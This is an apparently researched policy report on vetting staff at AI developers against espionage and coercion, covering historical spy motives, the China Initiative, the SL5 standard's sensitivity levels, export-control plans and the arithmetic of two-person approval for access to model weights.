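A well-known list of motives for spying consists of money, ideology, compromise or coercion, and ego. Charney (2014), in *The Psychology of Espionage*, traces it to Stanislav Levchenko, a KGB major who defected to the United States in 1979. Coercion is rare among known American spies. In Herbig's study of 209 people, it played some part in 11 cases, or about 5%. It was the main or only motive for five of the 68 who began spying between 1947 and 1979, and for nobody who began later.

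Herbig gives two reasons for the decline. After the Berlin Wall fell, Communist governments in Eastern Europe could no longer pressure people in the West through relatives who were unable to leave. Blackmailers also lost much of their power over gay people as American law and society became more accepting.

Her figures may not apply to an AI developer, because she studied only American citizens. The easiest people to coerce may be employees who are still citizens of an authoritarian state and have parents living there. Her sources also leave out anyone who came under pressure, refused and told nobody. But her figures could also overstate coercion, because captured spies have a reason to claim it if they hope for a shorter sentence.

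People can be coerced or recruited by several routes. For each one, vetting can identify a person who is vulnerable, but it can rarely detect the attempt itself.

### Threats to relatives abroad

Applicants list their close relatives on the clearance questionnaire, so an investigator can learn that an engineer's parents live in Tehran or Shanghai before a company hires her. The investigator cannot tell from the form whether anyone will threaten them. The threat may reach her through a phone call from her mother, and it will not appear in any police, credit or travel record.

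Transnational repression means governments' attempts to control or punish people who live abroad. Freedom House, an American research organisation, counted 1,219 physical incidents between 2014 and 2024, including assaults, abductions and unlawful deportations, and attributed them to 48 governments. The count leaves out threats to relatives, which are much harder to document. *Going after the family* (Moss, Michaelsen and Kennedy, 2022) describes how Middle Eastern governments have punished activists abroad by harming their relatives at home.

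American prosecutors said that people working for China brought a former official's elderly father to New Jersey in 2017 to press his son to return home. In 2023, a jury convicted three men over the campaign. Herbig's list includes Mohamad Soueid, who was accused of spying on Syrian protesters in America and received 18 months in prison for secretly working for the Syrian government.

Most documented pressure of this kind is meant to silence critics or bring home fugitives. It shows that several governments are able and willing to pressure people through their families, but not how often they do so to obtain technology. In Herbig's data, a threat to the spy or their family seems to have triggered the spying in only two of the 209 cases.

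### Blackmail over a secret

Vetting reduces the risk of blackmail when it leads people to disclose their secrets. Under ODNI's guidelines, hidden conduct is a concern if exposure could damage a person's standing, but taking steps to reduce that vulnerability counts in the person's favour. An engineer who has told the investigator about an affair need not fear that a blackmailer will tell the security office, though the blackmailer could still threaten to tell her husband.

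An investigator can't learn about a secret that has left no record and the person won't admit. New secrets also arise after the investigation. Herbig found that 20 of the 209 spies had begun an extramarital affair in the six months before they started spying, though this does not mean that anyone blackmailed them.

A foreign intelligence service may also create the secret it wants to exploit. According to Mint, OpenAI tells its staff about a US diplomat in Russia who was visited in his hotel room by a blonde woman with champagne. When he turned her away, the spies sent a red-haired woman, and then a young man. A diplomat who had nothing to hide could have had a compromising secret within days, and only he could have told his employer.

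### Exploiting debt

Continuous vetting finds debt more easily than any other vulnerability. An immediate financial crisis seems to have triggered the spying in 16 of Herbig's 209 cases, and threats in two. ODNI's guidelines treat gambling debts and reckless spending as warning signs, but make allowances for someone who fell behind because of illness or divorce and is acting responsibly.

A credit file doesn't show who has offered someone financial help, so a recruiter who pays a person's bills can remove the evidence of a money problem while making that person more dependent. Gregg Bergersen, a Pentagon weapons analyst with a gambling habit, became friends with Tai Shen Kuo, a businessman who was secretly gathering information for China. Kuo took Bergersen to Las Vegas and paid for his gambling.

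An employer can offer confidential debt advice or emergency loans, so that employees in financial trouble have an alternative to a recruiter's money. This costs little for a company that pays engineers several hundred thousand dollars a year, but it won't satisfy someone who simply wants to be richer.

### Slow cultivation

Kuo's friendship with another source shows how gradually recruitment can happen. In the late 1990s he met James Fondren, a retired Air Force officer, at a country club in Louisiana. Fondren was trying to start a consulting business. Kuo offered to pay him for opinion papers on Asia, supposedly for an academic friend in Hong Kong who was in fact Kuo's contact in the Chinese government.

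Fondren wrote about 30 papers between 1997 and 2008, for $800 to $1,500 each. In 2001 he returned to government work and regained a Top Secret clearance, and some of his later papers contained classified information. He had been Kuo's paid consultant for years by then, so no sudden approach alarmed him. Herbig describes research that explains this process through reciprocity, in which people who accept a favour feel obliged to return it and the favours can slowly grow.

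The rule on reporting friendships with foreign nationals would not have covered Kuo, because he had become an American citizen. He also told Bergersen that the information was going to Taiwan, and Bergersen may have found that easier to justify than helping China. The FBI found Kuo's name in the address book of another suspected spy, not through a vetting check.

The rule also fails when someone lies. Benjamin Bishop, a defence contractor in Hawaii with a Top Secret clearance, began a relationship with a Chinese graduate student he had met at a conference in 2011. She asked for help with her research, and he gave her classified information, including nuclear war plans. He changed her name to a man's on his disclosure forms.

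The desire to please a friend, relative or handler has become a more common motive for spying. It played a part for 22 of the 67 spies who began after 1990, up from six of the 68 in the earliest group. Catherine Marinis-Yaqub, a former CIA officer quoted by The Straits Times, trains executives to recognise spies who stage seemingly chance encounters at gyms and coffee shops. Such training seems more useful against these approaches than another database check, because the target may be the only honest person who knows about them. It also needs to cover flattering job offers, such as the one that prosecutors say a Saudi royal made to Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI.

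### How officials judge relatives and contacts abroad

Under Guideline B, on foreign influence, officials ask whether a relationship or financial interest abroad could divide a person's allegiance or expose them to pressure. They do not have to suspect the person of disloyalty. The country matters, particularly if it is known to seek secrets from Americans. A relative's job also matters, since a father who works for a security ministry is a greater concern than one who runs a bakery.

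Casual and rare contact can reduce the concern, as can ties to the United States so deep that officials can expect the applicant to put American interests first. Sharing a home with someone counts as a risk if that person, whatever their citizenship, could be a source of foreign pressure. Dual citizenship alone does not disqualify anyone, and ODNI forbids discrimination on the basis of national origin.

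Judges have ruled both for and against applicants in cases about foreign influence. In a case published by the Department of Defense (2017), officials objected to an applicant's ties to Afghanistan, but the applicant contested the objection and a judge granted access to sensitive information. Harvey (2026), an administrative judge, denied another applicant a clearance because of unresolved concerns about foreign influence. That applicant had applied in May 2024 and waited almost two years for the decision. An AI company would find it hard to keep a researcher away from sensitive work for that long.

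The guideline lists as a concern any sign that foreigners are trying to make a person more vulnerable to pressure, which can count against people who have done nothing wrong. An engineer may therefore become a greater security risk when a foreign recruiter approaches her. Reporting the approach promptly counts in her favour, but officials must still resolve any doubt against her.

### Do foreign ties predict spying?

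Herbig's data show that foreign ties are common among recent spies, including some born in the United States:

| Spies who began between 1990 and 2015 | Born in the US (44 people) | Naturalised citizens (23 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Relatives abroad | 9 (20%) | 22 (96%) |
| Business or personal contacts abroad | 19 (43%) | 20 (87%) |
| Cultural ties to another country | 14 (32%) | 20 (87%) |
| Divided loyalties among their motives | 13 (30%) | 17 (74%) |

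Divided loyalties were a motive for most of the naturalised spies, so foreign ties seem to help explain why people spy. But 13 of the 30 people with this motive were born in the United States. Walter Kendall Myers, for example, spied for Cuba because he believed in its revolution. Herbig warns against attributing the rise of divided loyalties only to naturalised citizens.

The small numbers also make the trend unstable. According to Washingtonian, an earlier PERSEREC study found that divided loyalties were the sole motive in 57% of cases after 1990. In Herbig's later data, they were the sole motive for nine of 67 people, or 13%. Even among the 22 people with a single motive, the figure is 41%. The later study included more cases and more kinds of offence.

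As with debt, the value of foreign ties as a warning sign depends on how common they are among loyal staff. At least 31 of the 67 recent spies, or 46%, had relatives abroad. If 10% of an organisation's loyal staff also have relatives abroad, such ties are 4.6 times as common among spies. If 40% do, as might be the case at an AI developer with many immigrant researchers, they are only about 1.2 times as common. At that 40% rate, with one spy among 5,000 staff, an employee with relatives abroad would have about a one in 4,300 chance of being the spy, compared with one in 5,000 for any employee. Treating relatives abroad as a warning sign would also put about 2,000 innocent people under suspicion.

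Population figures suggest a stronger link between birthplace and spying, but an even smaller risk from any one person. Using Nowrasteh's data on spies identified between 1990 and 2019, the Cato Institute estimates the annual chance of being an identified spy at one in 13.1 million for native-born Americans and one in 2.2 million for foreign-born residents. For people born in China, it is about one in 404,000, according to another Cato Institute article. This rate is about 32 times that of native-born Americans, but over 30 years it equals about one person in 13,500.

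These rates cover everyone, including children and people with no secrets to steal, so the rate among AI researchers could be much higher. Even if it were 100 times higher for researchers born in China, about 4,039 of every 4,040 would not become identified spies in a given year. Part of the difference between groups may come from their jobs, since immigrants from China are more likely than the average American to work in science and engineering. Investigators may also have looked harder at them.

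A ban on employees born in China would also miss many people who spy for it. Of the 276 people in the data who spied for China, 38% were born elsewhere, including 24% in the United States.

### The China Initiative

In November 2018 the Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a search for spies that concentrated on one country. It was mainly meant to pursue economic espionage and the theft of trade secrets, but prosecutors also used it against academics who had allegedly hidden Chinese funding or posts from American grant agencies.

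In December 2021 *MIT Technology Review* published an analysis of 77 cases with 148 defendants, 88% of whom were of Chinese heritage. Only about a quarter of the cases included charges under the Economic Espionage Act, and 40 defendants had pleaded guilty or lost at trial. Some of the others were abroad and some were still awaiting trial, so the lack of a conviction does not show that they were innocent.

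The Justice Department's China Initiative had some successes. In 2021, a jury convicted Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, of trying to steal aircraft engine technology. But a judge acquitted Anming Hu, a professor in Tennessee, that year, and prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen of MIT in January 2022. The department ended the initiative a month later. Matthew Olsen, who led its national security division, said he had found no racial bias in the prosecutions, but that grouping them under one name had created a harmful impression of bias.

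A separate inquiry by the National Institutes of Health, which fund medical research, looked at scientists' foreign ties. According to a report in *Science* that the Cato Institute cites, 54 scientists had lost their jobs as a result by June 2020, though losing a job over undisclosed funding is not evidence of spying.

Many scientists of Chinese descent became afraid. Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Caught in the crossfire*, surveyed 1,304 of them at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. About 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers in the United States, and 61% had thought about leaving, but 89% wanted to contribute to American leadership in science and technology. The sample was not random, and frightened people may have been more likely to respond, so the first two percentages could be too high. The survey also took place near the end of the initiative, when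 the failed prosecutions were in the news.

Both the fear and the unfairness matter for an AI developer. If researchers leave, a rival country may gain their knowledge without recruiting a spy. Those who stay may avoid the security office, even though they may be the employees most likely to be threatened through their families.

### States that can compel their citizens

The best argument for tighter restrictions is that, even if nearly all foreign employees are honest, a government can coerce them when it has power over their passports, savings and parents. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires citizens and organisations to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. Even if officials seldom invoke the law against employees abroad, they can question the employees' relatives or stop those relatives from leaving China.

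The share of cases linked to China supports this concern. The Record Online's *House report* cites Justice Department claims that 80% of the espionage cases prosecuted since 2018 would have benefited China and that 60% of trade secret cases have a link to the country. According to Mint, several Trump administration officials have called the employment of Chinese nationals at AI companies a security vulnerability and alleged that some of these employees share secrets with Beijing.

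The Justice Department's percentages show which country stood to benefit, but not how many of the defendants were Chinese citizens or acted under pressure. An American intelligence report described by The Washington Times (2022) says that China's intelligence services do not use race or ethnicity as their main criterion when recruiting. The services have reason to look for access and weaknesses in people of any background.

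Citizenship is also a poor measure of exposure to coercion. A Chinese citizen whose close family has moved to California may be harder to threaten than an American whose grandmother lives in Chengdu. The risk of coercion is therefore a reason to ask each person with highly sensitive access about their ties, and to plan for threats against them. It is a weaker reason to ban people by nationality, since a ban would leave the American with the grandmother unprotected. What foreign employees may access under export law is a separate question.

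### The theft of vetting records

Asking about these ties creates records that can be stolen. In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had taken background investigation records covering about 21.5 million people. Of these, 19.7 million had applied for an investigation, and most of the others were spouses or partners. The hackers also took about 5.6 million sets of fingerprints. In his 2024 talk, Jeffrey Ladish gave the total as 22 million records and attributed the theft to Chinese state hackers.

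Applicants had listed relatives, debts and foreign contacts so that the government could judge whether anyone had leverage over them. A foreign service could use the same answers to find that leverage. It could look for an employee with a sick parent abroad or large debts, and learn which friends might provide an introduction. Applicants can't change their fingerprints or family ties after the records are stolen, as they could a password.

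Ladish also described how China could use the stolen files to look for CIA officers working abroad under cover as diplomats. The CIA kept its records elsewhere, so China could compare a list of diplomats with the files and suspect anyone who was missing from them. Ladish said that the United States had to withdraw officers as a result. No public prosecution seems to describe China using the stolen records to blackmail someone into spying, though governments have good reasons to keep such a case secret.

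An AI developer that starts its own vetting programme should therefore collect less information than the government does. It may need to know that an employee has close family in a country that coerces people abroad, but it can leave the relatives' names and addresses out of its files until there is a threat. It could delete interview notes once it has made a decision, and keep the remaining records separate from the main personnel system. These limits would reduce what a thief could steal, though the company would lose some detail that might help a later investigation.

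### Making it safe to report a threat

When someone tries to recruit or coerce an employee, the most valuable warning is usually that employee's own report, but an employer can discourage such reports.

Suppose an engineer's brother is in custody abroad, and a caller offers to have him released in return for some files. She thinks there is a 10% chance that her employer will find out about the call if she says nothing. If losing her job is a harm of 1, and losing it and then being prosecuted is a harm of 6, staying silent has an expected harm of 0.6. If she would certainly lose her job for reporting the call, the harm is 1, so silence looks better. If only one in five employees who report a threat lose their jobs, the expected harm of reporting falls to 0.2, and reporting looks better.

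Penalties for concealing a threat can encourage people to report it, at least at first. But a coercer may begin with a small request, such as an internal phone list. Once an engineer has sent it, she can't report the threat without confessing to a leak, and the coercer can also use the penalty to control her. A company could promise leniency to employees who promptly report a minor disclosure made under threat. It could not promise immunity from prosecution, because the government decides whether to prosecute.

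Foreign employees have even more to lose by reporting a threat. An engineer on an H-1B, the most common American visa for skilled workers, normally has up to 60 days after losing her job to find another sponsor or leave the country. If her company dismisses her for reporting a threat from her home government, she could have to return to that country.

A safer process would let her speak to a trained person outside her management chain at any hour. The company would temporarily remove her access to model weights but keep paying her and give her other work. This would protect the company and let her truthfully tell the caller that she can't get the files. She would have a lawyer, and the company would help her contact the FBI. As soon as the danger had passed, she would get her access back, and her next performance review would not mention the episode.

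Helping her family is much harder. A company can pay for a lawyer abroad, or for relatives to move if they are free to leave. The government can help with visas and raise a detention with the country responsible. Publicity protects some prisoners but may anger the officials who hold others, so the family should have a say in whether to seek it. Nobody can promise to free her brother, and she may reasonably conclude that cooperating with the caller is his best hope. A developer should therefore not rely solely on employees to report coercion, and should arrange its systems so that no single employee can hand over the weights.

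There is little direct evidence on how well such a reporting scheme would work. Known spy cases rarely include people who reported an approach and then refused it. A company could at least count the reports it receives, record what happened to the people who made them, and share the totals with its staff. If 20 employees reported approaches last year and all 20 still work there, the next employee who is approached has a good reason to report it.

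Executives need the same process. They have wide access and public schedules, and subordinates may hesitate to question their friendships. The Straits Times linked the recent interest in this risk to unproven allegations, reported in November 2026, about the private life of Nvidia's chief executive. A security officer who learns of a threat to the chief executive should be able to take it directly to the board, since the chief executive may be able to dismiss employees who raise it.

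## Vetting schemes proposed for AI developers

People who want stricter vetting at AI developers disagree about who should carry it out. Some want the government to clear core staff as it clears nuclear weapons scientists. Others want companies to vet their own employees, either to an industry standard or as part of complying with export law. Some campaigners and officials would also restrict what foreign staff can see.

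### Government clearances for core staff

Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 proposal is the strictest. Besides clearances and constant monitoring, he wanted researchers to work in sealed facilities like those intelligence agencies use, have less freedom to leave, and get several people's approval before running any code. He expected the government to take over the most advanced work within a few years, so he was describing rules for a state project more than for an ordinary company.

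A company could not adopt his scheme by itself, because clearances need a government sponsor. It would also struggle to copy the integrity tests, because the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from screening staff with lie detectors. The Act exempts some contractors on national security work.

Nuclear law suggests a way around the sponsorship problem. Under the Department of Energy's *Personnel Security* (2022), officials decide who is eligible for access to classified information and to special nuclear material, such as plutonium and enriched uranium. Congress could pass a similar law requiring government approval for anyone able to copy the weights of a leading AI model. Congress would not have to classify the weights, and the requirement would apply to a small number of jobs instead of a whole company.

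ClearanceJobs imagines a government AI programme that guards model weights like weapons designs and relies on cleared engineers as gatekeepers. It calls personnel vetting "a central line of defense". The site, which makes its money from jobs for cleared workers, offers no evidence that clearances would stop more thefts than other measures. Nevo gives vetting a smaller role, as one part of a national programme that would also improve hardware, software and buildings.

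### The five levels of the SL5 standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed vetting scheme that companies would run themselves. It was written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025. The heads of security at OpenAI and other companies contributed to the first draft, dated March 2026, but do not necessarily endorse all of it. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so.

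The draft assumes an opponent equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. To defend against such an opponent, the company gives every job one of five sensitivity levels (SenL), according to its access to protected models and critical systems:

| Level | Vetting | Monitoring | Access rules and obligations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SenL-1: ordinary company access | Disclosure form and basic checks, repeated every 18 months | Periodic criminal checks and account audits | Standard confidentiality agreement and acknowledgement of monitoring |
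| SenL-2 | Same form, with checks that deepen at each level | As for SenL-1 | As for SenL-1 |
| SenL-3 | Same form, deeper checks | More intensive than SenL-2 | Must report foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Adds verified interviews with the employee and their referees | More intensive than SenL-3 | Must give notice of travel and accept two-person approval; needs an escort in the most secure areas |
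| SenL-5: custodians of model weights | As for SenL-4, repeated every 13 months | Intensive monitoring of their work on isolated systems | Special rules for custodians and restrictions after they leave; may enter the most secure areas unescorted, but never alone |

The task force defines the levels more fully in a separate framework. A change of role or a warning from continuous monitoring can also trigger a new screening.

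Thiergart and colleagues call the disclosure form a "Private SF-86", after the government questionnaire. It is weaker than the original because a company can check the answers only against sources that private employers may lawfully use, which normally excludes intelligence files and the FBI's fingerprint alerts. Lying to an employer also usually risks only the job, whereas a false answer on the government form is a federal crime.

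Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge these limits and leave open whether private vetting can ever be good enough for SL5. An undated revision of the rule, the SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, offers two options. A company can partner with the government and use its investigators and adjudicators, which would give the strongest assurance but might require a new law. Otherwise it can use the five levels without government help.

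The draft requires much more frequent screening than the government does, since cleared contractors now update their questionnaire only every five years. But it applies the full disclosure form to all staff. A company with 5,000 staff would have to rescreen at least 3,300 people a year, or about 13 every working day. It would also hold 5,000 files like those that hackers stole from the Office of Personnel Management in 2015. The workload and the risk of theft seem hard to justify for SenL-1 staff, who by definition cannot reach the most valuable assets, so a company could reasonably reserve the full form for the higher levels.

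The draft also does not settle how to screen foreign citizens and staff in overseas offices to an equivalent standard, or whether the monitoring would be practical under the privacy laws of California and Illinois. A developer headquartered in San Francisco would need answers to both questions before it could use the scheme.

### Technology control plans

American export law already gives companies a reason to check some of their staff. If a company shows controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States, the government treats this as an export to that person's country of nationality. A foreign person is roughly anyone who is not a citizen, a permanent resident or a protected person such as a refugee. Chip makers, defence firms and universities use technology control plans to set out who may see controlled technology and on what conditions.

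Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) argues that AI developers should adopt these plans too. Under the Commerce Department's guidance, a plan should include management commitment, physical and information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. An AI developer would have to adapt the information security. At a chip company, a log of opened files shows who has seen a controlled design, but an AI model can produce controlled information that was never in any file, for example when an employee tests whether an unreleased model can help make a chemical weapon. Just Security therefore recommends logging staff prompts to internal models and the models' outputs.

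Under this proposal, the depth of vetting depends on the harm an employee's access could cause:

- Most staff would need only a check of their immigration status and of government lists.
- Staff who query unreleased models or run tests involving weapons or hacking would face a review of their "substantive contacts" with certain countries. These include regular travel there, continuing contact with a country's agents or citizens, and business or financial ties.
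- The few who could move raw model weights or disable safeguards would complete a detailed questionnaire and undergo continuous vetting. The company would judge them under an adapted version of the government's adjudicative guidelines.

The idea of substantive contacts comes from American arms export rules, under which nationality alone does not always bar someone from access. Such contacts are a better guide to possible coercion than nationality, and checking them costs less than the SL5 form for ordinary staff. But a plan designed to prevent illegal exports concentrates on foreign persons. Unless the company applied the same checks to everyone with the same access, the plan would do little to stop an American from stealing files for a rival, as Anthony Levandowski did.

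A California law, the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act, complicates the deeper checks. An employer that hires an outside firm to investigate someone's background must tell the person in writing what the inquiry covers, get written permission and let them request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these rules can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence. He did not think a company should share a counterintelligence assessment with the job candidate.

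His objection makes sense for a planted applicant, who could learn from the report what gave them away, but an innocent applicant may need the same report to show that the investigator confused them with someone else. Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information and give the company only a recommendation about access. Congress could also override the state rules for a narrow set of AI jobs. Either change would make secret checks easier, so the employee would need someone independent to hear an appeal.

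Vetting does not replace an export licence where the law requires one. Some exceptions cover citizens of partner countries, but no comparable one covers Chinese citizens. Each licence application covers one employee, who must stay away from the controlled work until officials decide. Under the arms rules, the policy is to refuse licences for Chinese citizens. Just Security would exclude such employees from tests designed to draw weapons information out of a model, but not from advanced models in general.

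### Restrictions on foreign staff

Some campaigners think that companies should scrutinise foreign employees as a group much more closely. Amy Kremer, who chairs the advocacy group Humans First, argues that these employees could expose sensitive information without stealing a model, according to Mint's *AI national security threat*. A foreign government could benefit from learning what a company is working on, who its partners are and who it sees as its adversaries. She is right that small disclosures matter, since algorithmic secrets can be revealed in a short conversation. But American employees can reveal the same things, so this is an argument for protecting information from everyone who does not need it.

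A stronger reason is that an authoritarian government can put pressure on its citizens by threatening their relatives. Trump administration officials considered barring foreign employees from the most advanced models, according to a report in The Information that Just Security cites. Companies objected, and the president left the idea out of an executive order in June 2026.

Anthropic had to apply such a ban anyway for 18 days that month. On 12 June the Commerce Department told the company that it would need a licence to give any foreign person, anywhere, access to its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide. It also had to keep its own foreign-person employees from using them. The department withdrew the controls on 30 June after negotiations, but it could impose similar ones on another model. Neither side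 has published an estimate of how much research the company lost.

Even a permanent ban of this kind would not have covered the two best-documented cases at AI companies. Linwei Ding was already a permanent resident when he began copying Google's files. Abdulrahman Alfozan, the engineer accused of planting a recorder at OpenAI, is also a permanent resident, according to the Justice Department, so neither man was a foreign person under export law. A citizens-only rule would have covered both, but federal law generally bars companies from discriminating by citizenship in hiring unless a law or government contract requires it.

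Citizenship restrictions could deprive AI developers of many leading researchers. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, estimated that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. That figure includes naturalised citizens and may include Americans who studied abroad, neither of whom a ban on non-citizens would exclude. Companies do not publish the citizenship of their research staff, so outsiders cannot calculate the share that a ban would exclude.

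The think tank MacroPolo estimated that 38% of researchers who published at leading AI conferences in 2024 had taken their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier. China's government runs programmes to attract AI researchers, including some with no previous ties to the country. A researcher whom an American company turns away could therefore go to work for the rival that the restriction was meant to hinder.

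### What the government has offered

The main federal action on vetting at AI companies comes from a memorandum on military and intelligence uses of AI. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued in early June, directs the defence, energy and intelligence agencies to form partnerships with "willing" companies to protect advanced AI. These partnerships "may include" sharing threat intelligence, joint security tests, better protection for data centres and help with personnel vetting.

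The agencies had 120 days, which ended on 3 October. No agency appears to have announced a vetting partnership. One could exist in secret, and the memorandum provides for a classified annex. Later that month, a new White House body, the Super Intelligence Force, met for the first time. Its chair, Jay Clayton, cited the OpenAI case and said that commercial and state espionage were "realities", according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*. The force set up committees on reporting and response, critical infrastructure, and law enforcement and accountability. The account of the meeting does not mention vetting.

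The memorandum also leaves the hardest problems unsolved. It gives agencies no new legal power to clear people who do unclassified work, and it depends on Congress for funding. If DCSA did the checks, AI staff would join its backlog. The quickest useful help might be for officials to check a short list of people with access to model weights against intelligence files, then tell the company whether to limit anyone's access.

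Congress has addressed the subject in defence spending law. The Senate's bill for the 2026 fiscal year called for a partnership between the Pentagon and industry to protect advanced AI systems from digital and physical threats, according to Mondaq's *House/Senate Advance AI Provisions Via NDAA, Kicking Off Conference Process* (2025). The final act, signed in December 2025, required the Pentagon to develop a security framework for the AI it buys, including protection against insiders. The framework can affect developers that sell to the military, but it does not create a general vetting requirement for AI companies.

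For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 leaders and specialists from industry, government and civil society. The participants discussed vetting adapted to AI but did not rate it among the ten most important areas. Those ten included hardware that protects model weights while a computer is using them, and a tamper-resistant module for storing them. The ranking reflects the opinions of a small group, and some of the people who wrote the study work for companies that could profit from its recommendations. Even so, it suggests that many specialists would make the weights harder to copy before adapting vetting to AI.

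### Delay and dissent

Clearances take time that AI developers may not have. The SL5 Task Force wants companies to be able to switch to full security within six months. The full clearance process for high-risk jobs recently averaged 148 days, excluding the slowest tenth of cases, which is most of that period. A developer would therefore have to start clearing people long before it knew it needed to.

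A clearance also gives the government power over the person who holds it. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission withdrew Robert Oppenheimer's clearance by four votes to one, a day before his contract as an adviser was due to expire. He had lied to security officers during the war about being approached on behalf of the Soviet Union, so some of the commission's concern was legitimate. But he had also opposed a rapid programme to build the hydrogen bomb, and the board that first heard his case held this against him even though it accepted that he was loyal. In 2022 the energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, cancelled the decision because the process had been unfair.

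People who lose a clearance can get only limited help from the courts. Thomas Egan lost his job at a submarine base after the US Navy refused him a clearance because of his criminal record and past drinking. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled that the board that hears federal workers' appeals could not decide whether the refusal was justified. It said that nobody has a "right" to a clearance. Courts can still examine whether officials followed their own procedures, and later rules forbid officials from using clearances to punish whistle-blowers. But an employee who alleges retaliation must usually complain to other officials first.

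The government can also put pressure on a person's employer by suspending its staff's clearances. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revoke the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former head of the cybersecurity agency CISA who had rejected claims that the 2020 election was rigged. The same order suspended the clearances of staff at his employer, SentinelOne.

AI companies that depend on clearances would be exposed in the same way. NSPM-11 directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. One of those policies is that no company should be able to disable or substantially change an AI system the military relies on without the government's approval. If a company's clearances are sponsored through a contract, ending that contract could leave its staff without them. If the company also allowed only cleared people to work on its models, the government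 could halt its research by ending the contract, without having to win a dispute over safety or military use.

A company can reduce this risk by requiring government approval only for people who can copy or change the most valuable weights. A researcher who lost that approval could still study the model through an interface, publish criticism and speak to the board. A law that created a special clearance for AI could also let people appeal to an independent judge who is allowed to see the secret evidence. Appeals would slow some decisions, but the company could suspend access to the weights in the meantime.

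### Lessons from nuclear and biological work

The strictest American vetting requires more than a clearance. The Department of Energy's Human Reliability Program covers people who could, for example, handle nuclear explosives or large amounts of weapons material. They need a high-level clearance, and every year they have a supervisor's review, a medical and psychological assessment, a management evaluation and a security review. They also take random drug and alcohol tests. If a supervisor sees a serious warning sign, the programme removes the person from sensitive work immediately and investigates afterwards. The armed forces have a similar programme for people who work with nuclear weapons.

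These programmes include some of the features missing from continuous vetting. Someone who knows the employee has to think about them at least once a year, and access can end before anyone proves misconduct. But it is hard to know how much harm the programmes prevent, because nuclear sites also have guards, vaults and two-person rules, and no public study has compared similar sites with and without a reliability programme.

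Reliability programmes depend on colleagues to report each other's misconduct, and they can fail when colleagues don't. In 2014 the US Air Force found that dozens of missile launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had shared answers to proficiency tests or known that others were doing so. The officers were under the military's reliability programme, but investigators discovered the cheating only while looking into drug use. Cheating on a test is much less serious than misusing a weapon, but many carefully screened people had still kept quiet about it.

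The government considered a similar programme for biology after the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. In 2008 the FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an army laboratory, had sent the letters. He killed himself before prosecutors could charge him, and some scientists still doubt the case against him.

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the federal government, considered in 2009 whether to create a national reliability programme for scientists. It found little evidence that such programmes could predict which scientists would do harm, and it worried that a national one would drive good researchers out of the field. It advised against the programme and instead recommended strengthening existing checks and encouraging laboratory staff to take responsibility for reporting problems.

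In 2011, a panel of psychiatrists and other experts who had read Ivins's medical records with a court's permission reported that his history of mental illness should have disqualified him from a clearance. Officials could have obtained the records but did not. If the panel was right, the existing vetting rules might have worked had officials applied them. But the experts already knew that the FBI had accused Ivins, so his records may have looked more alarming to them than they would have in a routine check.

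In 2012 the government compromised by requiring laboratories to assess the suitability of people with access to the most dangerous germs and toxins, and to keep watching for problems afterwards, without extending this to all biologists. AI developers could do the same by limiting annual personal reviews to the custodians of model weights and the administrators who control access to them. The reviews should make sure that somebody notices when a custodian is in trouble and has the authority to suspend their access that day. This is a more realistic purpose than predicting who will become a thief.

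### What vetting adds when access is limited

Access limits can protect model weights even when vetting fails. Wilkins, summarising a Financial Times report in *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems*, writes that in 2025 OpenAI restricted which staff could see sensitive projects, a practice it calls "information tenting". The company also added fingerprint scanners to its offices and required approval for connections to the outside internet. Because the scanners only keep out people the company hasn't authorised, the limits on what trusted staff can reach do more against insiders.

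SL5 would go much further by isolating systems with direct access to model weights in "Weight Enclaves" and physically limiting how fast data can leave. Thiergart and colleagues have not yet set that limit. At one megabit per second, for example, copying two terabytes of weights would take about 185 days. If a theft takes months instead of hours, even a slow alert could arrive before the harm is done.

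Operations on the weights would also require approval from two people, at least one of them a SenL-5 custodian. Suppose that *n* people are able to approve a transfer of weights, and that each has the same independent chance *p* of being compromised. If one person is enough, the company is vulnerable when at least one of them is compromised:

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If two people must agree, it is vulnerable only when at least two are compromised. That means also subtracting the chance that exactly one is:

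1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> − *np*(1 − *p*)<sup>*n* − 1</sup>

The table uses invented values of *p* and supposes that better vetting could halve a 1% chance of compromise.

| People able to approve a transfer | Chance that each is compromised | Company vulnerable if one is enough | Company vulnerable if two must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1% | 87% | 60% |
| 200 | 0.5% | 63% | 26% |
| 20 | 1% | 18% | 1.7% |
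| 20 | 0.5% | 9.5% | 0.4% |

Access limits should come before better vetting. Cutting the number of people with access from 200 to 20 and requiring two approvals reduces the company's vulnerability from 87% to 1.7% with no change in vetting. Halving the risk each person poses, while leaving all 200 able to act alone, reduces it only to 63%.

They also make good vetting more valuable. If any one of 20 people can give approval alone, halving each person's risk roughly halves the company's. If two people must approve, halving each person's risk cuts the company's to about a quarter, because a thief needs two compromised people. A company can also interview 20 custodians carefully every year, which would be difficult with several thousand employees.

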